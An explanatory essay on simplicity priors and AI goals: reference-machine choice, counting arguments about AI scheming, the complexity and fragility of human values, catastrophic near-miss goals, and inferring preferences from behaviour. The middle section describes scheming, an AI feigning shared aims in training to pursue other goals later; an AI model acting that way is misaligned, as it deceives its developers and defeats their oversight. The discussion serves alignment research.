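Evidence about a particular mind's goal will often correct a bad choice of reference machine, but it can't when the possible goals predict the same observations. Suppose the agent at the railway junction has only ever had to choose among the three outcomes without a crash. Its choices fit the human goal and the catastrophic goal equally well, so they don't change the odds that the reference machine assigned to the two goals. Muhlstein proves more generally that, for any finite record of data and any finite set of hypotheses consistent with it, one can choose a language that puts the hypotheses' lengths in any order.

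In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) connects the problem to an old puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for the next one. Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s, but on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. Without an independent reason to reject that machine, seeing ten 0s in a row gives us no reason to expect another.

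Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that all universal priors agree in the long run. Any two of them give positive probability to the same events, so by a standard theorem, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Neth grants this but points out that no one can compute a universal prior. The usual response is to use a computable approximation, but different approximations may never come to agree.

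The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior rules out some computable pattern. For any computable prior over binary sequences, we can construct a sequence that starts with 0 and continues with 1 whenever the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, and with 0 otherwise. After the first digit, the prior never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. A program can generate this sequence because the prior is computable. Different priors can rule out different patterns.

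For example, a prior that treats every digit as a fair coin flip never learns to predict a sequence consisting only of 0s. After a million 0s it still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, while another prior could have been certain of it from the beginning. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that two such priors may move towards total disagreement as they receive the same evidence. One could allow only approximations that are sure to converge with each other, but they would all have to rule out the same computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff wanted to avoid. Neth's dilemma is therefore a choice between a prior that no one can use and one whose arbitrary features might keep affecting its predictions however much evidence it receives. This leaves open whether the approximations people would actually choose disagree about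 ordinary data.

Even the ideal form of the reply applies only where data arrive, so it doesn't cover claims about how common different goals are among possible minds. Agents also have to be willing to collect the data. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that eventually does well on any reference machine because it explores more, but it sometimes takes exploratory actions that it knows will very likely turn out extremely badly.

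### The search for a natural machine

The rigged machines look contrived, so one might want a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt that Leike and Hutter discuss, in 2010. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when the interpreter is short. If the process settled down, the share of time spent at each machine would weight the machines in a way that did not depend on the starting point. Müller proved that no stable set of shares exists, so the process never settles down.

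A more modest proposal, which goes back to Hutter, is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that have short interpreters in both directions. This rules out the Dovetail machine when the chosen goal is complicated, because one of the interpreters has to contain the goal, but it still allows a machine rigged in favour of a simple goal. For example, one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines makes the agent follow a policy whenever that policy offers more than 0.01, yet it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the policy, but it can still be very short if the policy is to always do nothing.

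The test is therefore not neutral in the debate about possible minds. It would reject a machine with a full statement of human values built in, if that statement is long on the reference machine, but accept one with a paperclip goal built in. The test also needs a reference machine on which to measure the interpreters, so, as Leike and Hutter observe, it only moves the choice from one machine to another.

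Muhlstein argues that every universal language is the simplest to describe when the description is written in that language, because it needs an interpreter for every other language but not for itself. If so, we can't identify a privileged machine by asking which is simplest to describe. On the Dovetail machine with k = 10, for instance, the extra part that makes it look contrived takes no bits to specify, while getting back to the ordinary machine takes 10 bits.

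The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective, so that one goal can be simpler than another regardless of the language used to describe them. The theorems do not refute this view, but they do mean that the definition of description length doesn't determine the objective ordering, so a realist has to argue for a particular language on other grounds.

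Still, in practice people don't choose among all possible machines. Suppose that every language anyone would seriously propose has an interpreter of at most 10,000 bits in each of the others. If two goals differ in length by more than 20,000 bits in one of these languages, the same goal will be shorter in all of them. So if human values took a million bits to state and a paperclip goal took a thousand, the paperclip goal would be simpler whichever of these languages was used. For two goals of a few hundred bits each, the order could easily depend on the language. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim that the machine hardly matters, but it depends on the estimates of length and on a family of languages that humans designed for their own purposes.

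The Dovetail post suggests another way to break the tie by choosing a machine whose biases match those of a real learning algorithm. That machine would be privileged for predicting what the algorithm produces. Finding it requires experiments on how training behaves, and another algorithm might need a different machine.

### Adding background knowledge or averaging

Another reply is to measure the conditional description length K(x | y), where y is a large body of background knowledge. If y also contains interpreters for the usual programming languages, switching between these languages adds only the few bits needed to specify the right interpreter.

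This greatly reduces the disagreement between ordinary languages, but it has no effect on a rigged machine. The Dovetail machine can ignore y and output the goal it was built to favour whenever there is a 0 among the first k bits. The reply also replaces one choice with another, since someone has to decide what y contains. A goal about human welfare might have a very short description given an encyclopaedia and a very long one given only the laws of physics.

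Muhlstein accepts that learning always starts from some initial guess, and tries to justify that guess by its history instead of by logic. In this account, scientists inherit beliefs from earlier scientists, and before that from culture and biological evolution, and each stage has revised those beliefs in light of experience. This is a reasonable defence of human expectations about emeralds, because many observations have tested them, but a weaker one of human expectations about the goals of minds in general, since all the minds humans have known evolved on one planet.

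If no machine is privileged, one might take an average over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, examines priors of this form:

P(x) = the sum of w(U) × P_U(x) over every universal machine U,

where P_U is the universal prior for machine U, and w(U) is the weight of that machine. Young proves that the priors one can obtain in this way are exactly the priors that one can obtain from single machines.

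One half of this result follows from constructing a single machine that reads a codeword selecting U and then runs the rest of its input on U. If the codewords have the right lengths, this machine's prior is the average. The other half is that every universal prior is already such an average for some choice of weights. So averaging doesn't exclude any universal prior, even those of the rigged machines. If the average gives half its weight to the Dovetail machine with k = 10, the catastrophic goal still has at least 49.9% of the probability. The weights can't all be equal either, because there are infinitely many universal machines.

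Young set out to model how a system such as a language model learns from a collection of texts, and averaging does help in that setting. Each text shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well, and the average excess error converges to zero as the collection grows. If someone had a large random sample of minds with known goals, they could use the same method to learn how common different goals are. Without such a sample, the result depends on the initial weights.

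### Counting functions and counting programs

In 2024, a dispute over AI "scheming" raised the question whether weighting by length needs any assumptions. An AI schemes if it pretends to share its developers' aims during training so it can pursue other goals later. One of Carlsmith's arguments for taking this seriously is that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while the goals that would make it behave well for honest reasons are much more specific.

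Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning leads to an obviously false conclusion. They discuss a neural network that learned addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 examples right, whatever they output for the other pairs. Nearly all of these functions are useless for addition, so counting them suggests that the network will memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to solve new problems. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and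 "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments that the count should have been of programs rather than functions. Suppose a program that adds correctly takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorises the examples takes 2,000 bits, plus 500 bits that fix its answers to new problems and can have any values. Of all 2,500-bit input tapes, 2^1,500 start with the adding program and only 2^500 start with the memorising one. Memorising allows for many more functions, but the tapes that add outnumber those that memorise by 2^1,000 to 1.

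Hubinger also posed this as an exercise in which a learner is given data points on a straight line and can either learn the line or memorise the points. The faulty argument is that memorising should have more total weight because there are many ways to memorise the points and then do something arbitrary elsewhere, but only one way to implement the line. Hubinger rejects the last claim because many programs compute the same line, including the shortest one with any amount of irrelevant material added. When these all count, the line has more weight.

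But counting programs doesn't always favour the simplest individual goal. In Hubinger's example, an aligned goal takes a bits. A deceptive system needs l bits to specify that it has some long-term goal, and b more bits to specify which one. Suppose a is 50, l is 20 and b is 100. Each deceptive goal takes 120 bits and is far less likely than the aligned one. But if all 2^100 ways of filling in the last 100 bits produce a long-term goal, the deceptive goals together have a weight of 2^-20, about a billion times the aligned goal's weight of 2^-50.

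Another commenter pointed out that many goals might also lead to good performance in training without deception, and Hubinger agreed. The conclusion also requires l to be smaller than a, which depends on the reference machine as much as on the goals. A machine with a one-bit code for the aligned goal would reverse the conclusion. Hubinger's method therefore corrects a counting mistake, but it can't show which goals are likely until someone chooses a reference machine.

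Belrose answered that this was not really indifference, because a weighting that favours short programs exponentially is "baking in substantive assumptions about what's more likely". Hubinger replied that the only assumption is that each new bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose knew how the weighting follows from this but still would not call it indifferent, since the strong bias towards short programs comes from requiring programs to halt.

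Hubinger is right that the exponential weighting follows from fair coin flips. But the Dovetail machine also runs on fair coin flips, and with k = 10 at least 1,023 out of every 1,024 random tapes produce the same goal. Treating input bits neutrally can therefore still produce an extreme bias between goals. The bias comes from the machine, which determines what each input means, so Belrose is right that the weighting rests on a substantive assumption.

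Even on a given machine, generating code by coin flips doesn't determine how to weight a goal. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang starts from random code, as Hubinger does, and gives each hypothesis the combined weight of all the codes that specify it. For the probabilistic hypotheses in Lang's set-up, changing the machine can alter these weights by more than any constant factor, so even the invariance theorem's guarantee fails.

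Lang also doubts that the coding theorem, which lets one count only the shortest program instead of all of them, extends from strings to functions. The proof for strings relies on recognising when a program has produced a given string, but no algorithm can recognise in general whether two programs would return the same number for every possible outcome. A goal with no short program but a vast number of long ones might therefore have much more weight than 2^-K. Anyone weighting goals would then have to choose between measuring the shortest program and adding up all of them, which could give different results.

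Belrose and Pope identify a related risk of circularity. If a good language is one that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely", and a goal's simplicity is no evidence that it is likely. Avoiding this requires a reason for choosing the language that doesn't depend on which goals are likely. Hubinger acknowledged that the choice of Turing machine is open, and suggested choosing one whose prior generalises well, since neural networks do. Belrose saw no reason to expect arguments about Turing machines to apply to neural networks at all. Hubinger was also happy to count settings of a network's parameters instead of programs, but thought nobody yet understood the space of parameters well enough to do this effectively.

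## How long a description of human values would be

The usual programming languages are certain to agree about which of two goals is simpler only if the lengths of the goals' descriptions differ greatly. Nobody can prove that a description of human values is that much longer than a description of a goal like making paperclips, so the difference has to be estimated.

### The complexity of value thesis

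Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, is the best-known defender of the view that a description of human values would be long. An older version of *complexity of value* defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and do not compress to a few simple rules. The later *complexity of value* entry, which Yudkowsky edited with others, makes a narrower claim: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A meta solution is indirect, for example having the AI ask people about ambiguous cases or work out what they would want. The older version would be true and the later one false if human values took an enormously long description but some crude goal would still produce a future that people liked.

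Much of the thesis's intuitive appeal comes from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, novelty and a good reputation. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) cites the 1973 edition of Frankena's textbook *Ethics*.

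Treating some values as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, might shorten the list, but the *complexity of value* entry argues that this works only for an agent with few options. An agent that can change the world only slightly might make people happier by giving them a little more freedom. A very powerful agent that cared only about happiness would do better to fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no reason to preserve freedom.

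The entry also describes a hypothetical person explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a convincing virtual world. Each time, the person corrects the AI by adding a fact that didn't follow from the earlier ones, such as that friends should be real people. If many corrections are needed, the full specification is long.

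Frankena's list is only about 600 characters long, or about 5,000 bits at eight bits per character, and a compression program would shrink it further. If a full description of human values is long, the extra length must come from specifying what the words mean and how the items trade off against each other.

The entry also cites the fact that most strings don't compress as evidence that human values are complex. But this fact applies to strings chosen by coin flips, and human values did not arise that way. Anyone who weights goals by the universal prior also starts from the opposite assumption, since that prior favours strings with short descriptions. The case for complexity therefore has to come from what we know about how human values arose.

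### Evolution's many drives

Yudkowsky gives that history in the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection promotes genes by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of themselves they leave. A creature could in principle care only about this criterion. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures don't reproduce, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. Humans are not like this, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

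Yudkowsky argues that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Selection instead built brains that found fat and sugar rewarding, because those rewards came soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from them. It did the same for sex, status, helping siblings and forming alliances. When animals capable of general planning evolved, they planned how to get more of the existing rewards. Replacing all the rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the whole system at once, but selection works by small changes, so humans ended up with many separate desires.

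This is good evidence that human motivation has many parts, but it doesn't show how many bits it takes to describe them. A thousand drives of a thousand bits each would total a million bits. But a drive like "the signal from this taste receptor is rewarding" might take far fewer than a thousand, if the bits needed to describe the body aren't counted.

It also explains the motives people have now, which may not be the values they would keep after reflection. The computer engineer Wei Dai has asked why the results of reflection should be complex at all. People already disown some of their impulses, and someone with a strong intuition that morality is simple might disown most of them. Defenders of complexity can answer that holding certain values gives people a reason to keep them. A person who loves their family and wants varied experiences will probably not choose to become someone who doesn't.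 But this depends on the values a person starts with, so two people could reflect carefully and end up with values whose descriptions differ greatly in length.

Even the simplest-sounding moral theories leave many details unspecified. A program that maximised pleasure would have to determine which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether storing a larger number in a reward register makes a mind happier, and how to compare infinite worlds. Utilitarians have not settled these questions, which suggests that a full description of their theories would be longer than it first appears. But this is weak evidence that a description of human values would be even longer.

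### Four lengths

People who disagree about the complexity of human values often have different quantities in mind. Let V be a full description of human values, written as a program that scores every outcome as humans would by their own considered standards. Let W be a world model, the part of an agent that represents how the world is.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| K(V) | human values in full, starting from nothing |
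| K(V \| W) | human values in full, for a program that can look things up in W |
| K(g) | the simplest acceptable goal, whether or not it resembles V |
| K(a) | the simplest goal that resembles V closely enough to be acceptable |

If V is itself acceptable, then

K(g) ≤ K(a) ≤ K(V).

This is because V is one of the goals that resemble V, and every goal that qualifies as a is also a candidate for g. The conditional length K(V | W) is also at most K(V), up to a constant, but it can be larger or smaller than either of the other two.

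The gaps could be huge. By the chain rule, K(V) is at most about K(W) + K(V | W), and nearly all of the total might belong to W. Someone who says that values take a billion bits and someone who says they take a few thousand could agree about every fact, if one of them is counting the concepts of friendship and fairness and the other is assuming that the agent already has them. A world model also shortens rival goals, so what matters for the odds is how much each goal saves. (What a pointer into a world model costs is a question about trained systems.)

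The universal prior guarantees acceptable goals a minimum total weight that depends on K(g), the length of the shortest description of an acceptable goal g. Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about K(V), the length of the shortest description of human values. The thesis that there is no simple, non-meta solution is about K(g), but it excludes indirect goals.

### Upper bounds from genes and culture

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People inherit two copies, but these differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so describing the second copy given the first takes roughly another 40 million bits.

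Most of the genome probably has no bearing on motivation. Between 1% and 2% of it codes for proteins, and comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves something like a tenth, or 620 million bits. Much of that tenth is for building livers, bones and immune systems. Nobody knows how much of it affects what people want. If a tenth of it did, that would be 62 million bits, or about 8 megabytes.

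A genome, though, is more like a program for a machine that consists of an egg cell, a womb and the laws of chemistry. A complete description of human values would have to include that machine, a person's experience, and a procedure for working out the person's values from their adult brain. The 62 million bits are also only the length given the rest of the genome. Genes that influence affection for one's children can be short because they act on eyes, hormones and learning systems that other genes build, and without those systems they would specify nothing about children.

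Learning could add a great deal. Suppose someone hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years, or about 330 million words. At 10 bits a word, which allows for the predictability of language, this comes to 3.3 billion bits, about half the genome. This excludes everything else the person saw and did. The brain gives a much looser bound. It has on the order of 100 trillion connections between neurons, which would take 500 trillion bits to describe at 5 bits each.

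| Description | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the preserved part of the genome | 62 million |
| The preserved part of the genome | 620 million |
| Thirty years of words | 3.3 billion |
| The whole genome | 6.2 billion |
| The connections in one brain | 500 trillion |

Most of what a person learns is about the world, such as where the shops are or how to drive. This knowledge belongs to W, so K(V | W) excludes it. But people also learn what counts as an insult or a fair wage, and it is hard to say whether those are facts about the world or parts of their values.

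These numbers are upper bounds, so they rule out the idea that human values are inexhaustible. A complete description of one human being would fit in a modest data centre, and the inherited part would fit on a phone. The bounds don't show that human values are complex, because the shortest description could be much shorter, as it is for a gigabyte of digits of pi, which a short program can generate.

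### Descriptions that point at people

A description of human values could specify where to find a person who holds them instead of spelling them out. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe have a short description, a program could use it to simulate the universe and find a particular person by place and time. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so 268 bits are enough to specify one cubic metre. Another 59 bits specify one second in the universe's 13.8 billion years. Locating the person therefore adds 327 bits to the description of the physics and initial state.

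If quantum events are random, however, the program must specify their outcomes, or it will simulate a universe in which humans never evolved. The accidents that shaped the genome resulted partly from such events, so a description that starts from physics may have to include them after all. It could leave them out by accepting any species sufficiently like humans. The *complexity of value* entry considers such a case, a machine with perhaps 100 internal states that re-runs whole evolutionary histories until it finds creatures resembling humanity. The entry excludes this from the thesis because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of sentient beings. The universal prior does not exclude it, because the prior depends on a program's length and not its running time.

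A description that locates people must also specify what they want. One way to do this is to define the goal as whatever they would want after long reflection, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote out a formal version in 2012. It starts with a recording of a person's brain or behaviour and uses a universal prior to define a mathematical model of the person who produced it. The definition then places the model in a simulated environment with practically unlimited time and computing power, where the simulated person can think, run further simulations and consult others. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the simulated person finally outputs.

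The definition specifies a particular function even if nobody runs the simulation, just as "the 10^100th digit of pi" specifies a particular digit. An AI could act on its best guess about what that function is. Because the recording was made in the past, the AI also couldn't change its goal by manipulating people in the present.

The instructions might be quite short. If they were a thousand lines of code at 40 characters a line, they would take 320,000 bits before compression. The recording has to be detailed enough to single out the person, and it could be much longer than the code unless a program can extract it from a world model.

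The short description doesn't specify which people to ask, what to tell them, how long they should reflect, or what to do when they disagree. If the results of reflection depend on the starting conditions, these choices are part of the goal. The simplest program that fits the recording may also behave differently from the person in an environment that no human has ever been in, so even a precise definition could specify the wrong thing.

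Indirect goals are the best reason to think that K(g) is far below K(V). An indirect goal that worked and took only 20,000 bits would be much easier to write down than a full description of human values. But it would still be very unlikely to be drawn at random, because the universal prior would favor a 1,000-bit inhuman goal over it by 2^19,000 to 1.

### Complex values and simple futures

Dai has also questioned the step from complex values to complex outcomes. In Dai's example, an alien has all the values of a typical human plus a dominant wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While it cannot fulfil that wish, the alien behaves much like a human. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the AI turns nearly everything into that one kind of matter, even though the alien's values take slightly longer to describe than human ones.

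Humans may be similar to the alien. Many human values, such as friendship, are easy to satisfy given enough resources, and resources beyond that add little. Suppose that ten such values are worth at most 1 unit each, and that an eleventh is worth 1 unit for every galaxy devoted to it. With 100 billion galaxies, an AI that pursued only the eleventh would lose at most 10 units out of about 100 billion. If something like this were true, people could get nearly everything they want from an AI that had only the few values that keep benefiting from more resources, and they might be able to write those values down by hand.

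The arithmetic works only if each value contributes to the total independently. If the values multiply instead, so that the eleventh value is worth nothing without friendship, then leaving friendship out loses everything. Dai acknowledged this and offered the idea as worth investigating, but warned that underestimating the complexity of values might be the more dangerous mistake.

The length of an outcome and the length of a goal are in fact closely related. Take a finite set of possible outcomes, and an agent powerful enough to bring about any of them. If some good outcome x has a short description, then so does an acceptable goal, which gives a score of 1 to x and 0 to everything else. Conversely, if g is an acceptable goal, a program can score every outcome with g and print the first of the best ones, which is good by the definition of "acceptable". So, given the set of outcomes and up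 to a constant,

K(simplest acceptable goal) = K(simplest good outcome).

A simple goal would therefore be enough if, and only if, some good future has a short description. Such a future could still be varied. A few lines of code generate the endless detail of the Mandelbrot set, and a short program might generate a universe full of different and worthwhile lives. But nobody knows how to find that program, or how to check that the lives are worthwhile without already having a description of what makes a life worthwhile.

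### How much an error costs

Yudkowsky thinks that a rough description of human values would not be enough, which would make their length more of a problem. He coined the use of "fragile" for this idea in 2009. According to the *complexity of value* entry, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance because the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it. The older version compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

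Katja Grace challenges this argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. In the usual examples, someone who has spent no time describing human values forgets consciousness or boredom. Grace thinks a hundred people working for a hundred years might get quite close. The difficulty would be knowing what to write, since length would not be an obstacle. If each wrote 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 2.5 billion words, or about 25 billion bits, four times the length of the genome.

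Grace expects machine learning to capture human values better than any written description. Someone trying to define a human face by hand might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from many pictures nearly always includes them in the faces it produces. A learned version of human values would also contain errors, but it probably wouldn't omit a whole dimension.

Critics reply that generating a typical face is the wrong test, because an AI that optimises the future looks for whatever scores highest on its learned standard. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, without steering the search towards natural pictures, they tend to get noise and odd high-frequency patterns. This objection is serious for an AI that searches without limit for the highest score, but weaker for one that picks from options similar to those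 it learned from.

The meaning of "close" is also disputed. Two descriptions that people find nearly identical might be far apart in the AI's internal representation, and vice versa. Training on richer data might bring the AI's notion of similarity closer to people's, but confirming this is a separate problem.

Grace's other doubt is about timing. A small error is permanent if an AI takes over suddenly with its values fixed. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them. This is a fair point about AI risk, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about uncorrected errors. How fragile values are depends on the kind of error in the goal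 and what happens afterwards, so people who agree about human values can still disagree about their fragility if they imagine different futures.

### Catastrophic near-misses

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves results about the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which an AI optimises without limit for a goal close to the human one. In the finite version, the test guarantees that the two goals disagree on at most a fraction β of all possible states. A goal is fully catastrophic if pursuing it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, however the AI optimises.

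Goals assign each state a value between 0 and 1. If humans don't consider all states equally good and consider none perfect, a fully catastrophic goal can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Disagreement about one state is enough, because the proof takes the human goal and changes only the value of the worst state, to 1. The railway junction has two switches and therefore four states, so the threshold is one in four. With 10 switches it would be one in 1,024, and with 30 about one in a billion.

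The threshold is higher if humans regard some states as perfect. Suppose they give the top score to 99 states out of 1,000 and use at least three scores in total. A fully catastrophic goal must score all 99 lower than humans do, because otherwise the AI might settle on one of them, and it must also score a terrible state higher. This requires 100 disagreements, so any tolerance below 10% excludes such a goal. A tolerance below 10% can still admit goals that turn out badly under some ways of optimising.

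In the continuous version, a state is a point in a bounded space, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms, and values change smoothly between states. The test ignores disagreements smaller than some tolerance and limits the probability of larger ones. However strict the tolerance and the probability limit are, a fully catastrophic goal can pass as long as both are above zero. One such goal is the human goal with a thin spike in value added at the worst state. A thinner spike passes a stricter test, and an unlimited optimiser still chooses the worst state.

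Limited optimisers behave differently. The paper's main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × value), where k is its power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four states at the junction start out equally likely, the goal that ranks the crash highest has these effects:

| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
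|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The rarer a bad state is, the more optimisation power an AI needs to reach it. If the AI's goal gives 500,000 states a value of 0.9 and one disastrous state a value of 1, the optimisation power k must be about 131 for the disastrous state to be as likely as all the others combined. The researchers therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the top one.

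Getting the list of values right isn't enough either, because the AI may trade them off differently from humans. A third set of results assumes that humans care about several attributes of the world, and that training guarantees the AI cares about all of them and wants more of each. A restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still maximise its own mixture of the two by serving as many meals as possible and satisfying nobody. The AI will at least reach a combination where no attribute can rise without another falling, so the worst it can do depends on which combinations are possible.

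A different kind of test does give protection. Suppose that the human goal f and the AI's goal g differ by at most ε at every state, with no exceptions. If x is the best state for the AI and y the best for humans, then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε.

If an AI's score for every possible state is within ε of that state's value to humans, the state it scores highest is at most 2ε worse for humans than the best one. But "every possible state" includes states that nobody has ever seen or imagined, and a test that samples states can't rule out a large error in a state it didn't sample.

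The theorems leave open how likely training is to produce a catastrophic near-miss, and description length doesn't rule one out. If there are finitely many states, a program can score each one by the human goal, find the worst, and return 1 for it. This adds only a fixed number of instructions, so a catastrophic goal can be almost as short as the human goal it modifies. But countless harmless variations are also almost as short, and the researchers describe the catastrophic one as unnatural. They expect that when the test is strict, the most natural goals that pass it will be well aligned with human values.

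## What human behaviour shows about human goals under a simplicity prior

Estimating how many bits it takes to describe human values requires assuming that those values are definite. Nobody has a full description of them, so someone would have to infer them from what people do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that looking for the simplest goal that explains a person's behaviour fails even with unlimited observations, because people make mistakes and the observer has to work out which actions are mistakes.

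### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person's behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner. The reward scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward into choices and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

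Suppose Ana can choose between soup and cake twice a day, and she always picks soup at lunch and cake in the evening. Most people would guess that she wants to eat healthily but gives in when she is tired. On this account, soup has a reward of 1 and cake a reward of 0 at both meals, and her planner picks the better food at lunch and the worse one in the evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations, which can be made to fit any behaviour at all:

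- An indifferent planner ignores the reward. Ana's would consist of the instruction "soup at lunch, cake in the evening", and her reward could be 0 for everything. She wants nothing and follows a script.
- A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits Ana if soup at lunch and cake in the evening each have a reward of 1, and the alternatives have 0. She then never makes a mistake, because whatever she does is what she wants.
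- An anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. It fits if soup at lunch and cake in the evening each have a reward of −1, and the alternatives have 0. Ana then gets every meal wrong.

One can also reverse the sensible explanation by giving soup a reward of −1 and having the planner pick the worse food at lunch and the better one in the evening. All five explanations predict the same choices for ever, but an AI that tried to maximise Ana's reward would serve her different meals:

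| Explanation | Lunch | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | soup | soup |
| Indifferent | anything | anything |
| Greedy | soup | cake |
| Anti-greedy | cake | soup |
| Sensible, reversed | cake | cake |

Every possible reward is compatible with every possible policy, since some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. An AI can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible.

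This problem differs from a more familiar one in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Researchers there usually assume a particular planner, such as one that mostly picks good actions but makes random errors. Even then, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, many different rewards produce the same behaviour. For example, a bonus for entering a state can be cancelled by a matching penalty for leaving it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these rewards can imply different behaviour once the environment changes, and reports a proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. More data can therefore resolve that ambiguity, but not uncertainty about the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has all the data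 there could be.

### The shortest explanations

A simplicity prior is the usual remedy when too many hypotheses fit the data. Here it would give each pair of planner p and reward R a weight of about 2^-K(p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Let π be the person's policy. A program that outputs any compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward and output π. A program that outputs π needs only a few more to build any of the degenerate pairs. Putting the two steps together gives

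K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), so no explanation can be more than c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. Reversing a pair also takes only a few instructions, and reversing it twice restores the original. The lengths of a pair and its reversal therefore differ by at most c.

The size of c depends on the language, and a language designed to favour the sensible pair could make c too large for the results to be useful. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if building the degenerate pairs and reversing a pair never add more than c bits. They consider a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively small. Ordinary programming languages should qualify, since a greedy planner can be written as a short loop and a reversal takes only a couple of minus signs. This assumption is mild, but it is still a choice of encoding that the theorems don't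 justify.

A degenerate pair within c bits of the shortest could also still be longer than the sensible pair. If c is 20, the prior could favour the sensible pair by a million to one. To conclude that Occam's razor picks a wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be much longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments.

Human biases are detailed, and a sensible planner has to include the strength of each one. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a mistake also depends partly on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after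 hearing an argument. A sensible pair of planner and goals therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring what people want from how they behave.

### Whether Occam's razor might suffice after all

These arguments support the claim that the sensible pair has a long description, but human behaviour does too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by combining a description of what the person wants with a description of how they choose. The degenerate pairs would then contain this program plus a few extra instructions, so the sensible pair would be slightly shorter and Occam's razor would select it.

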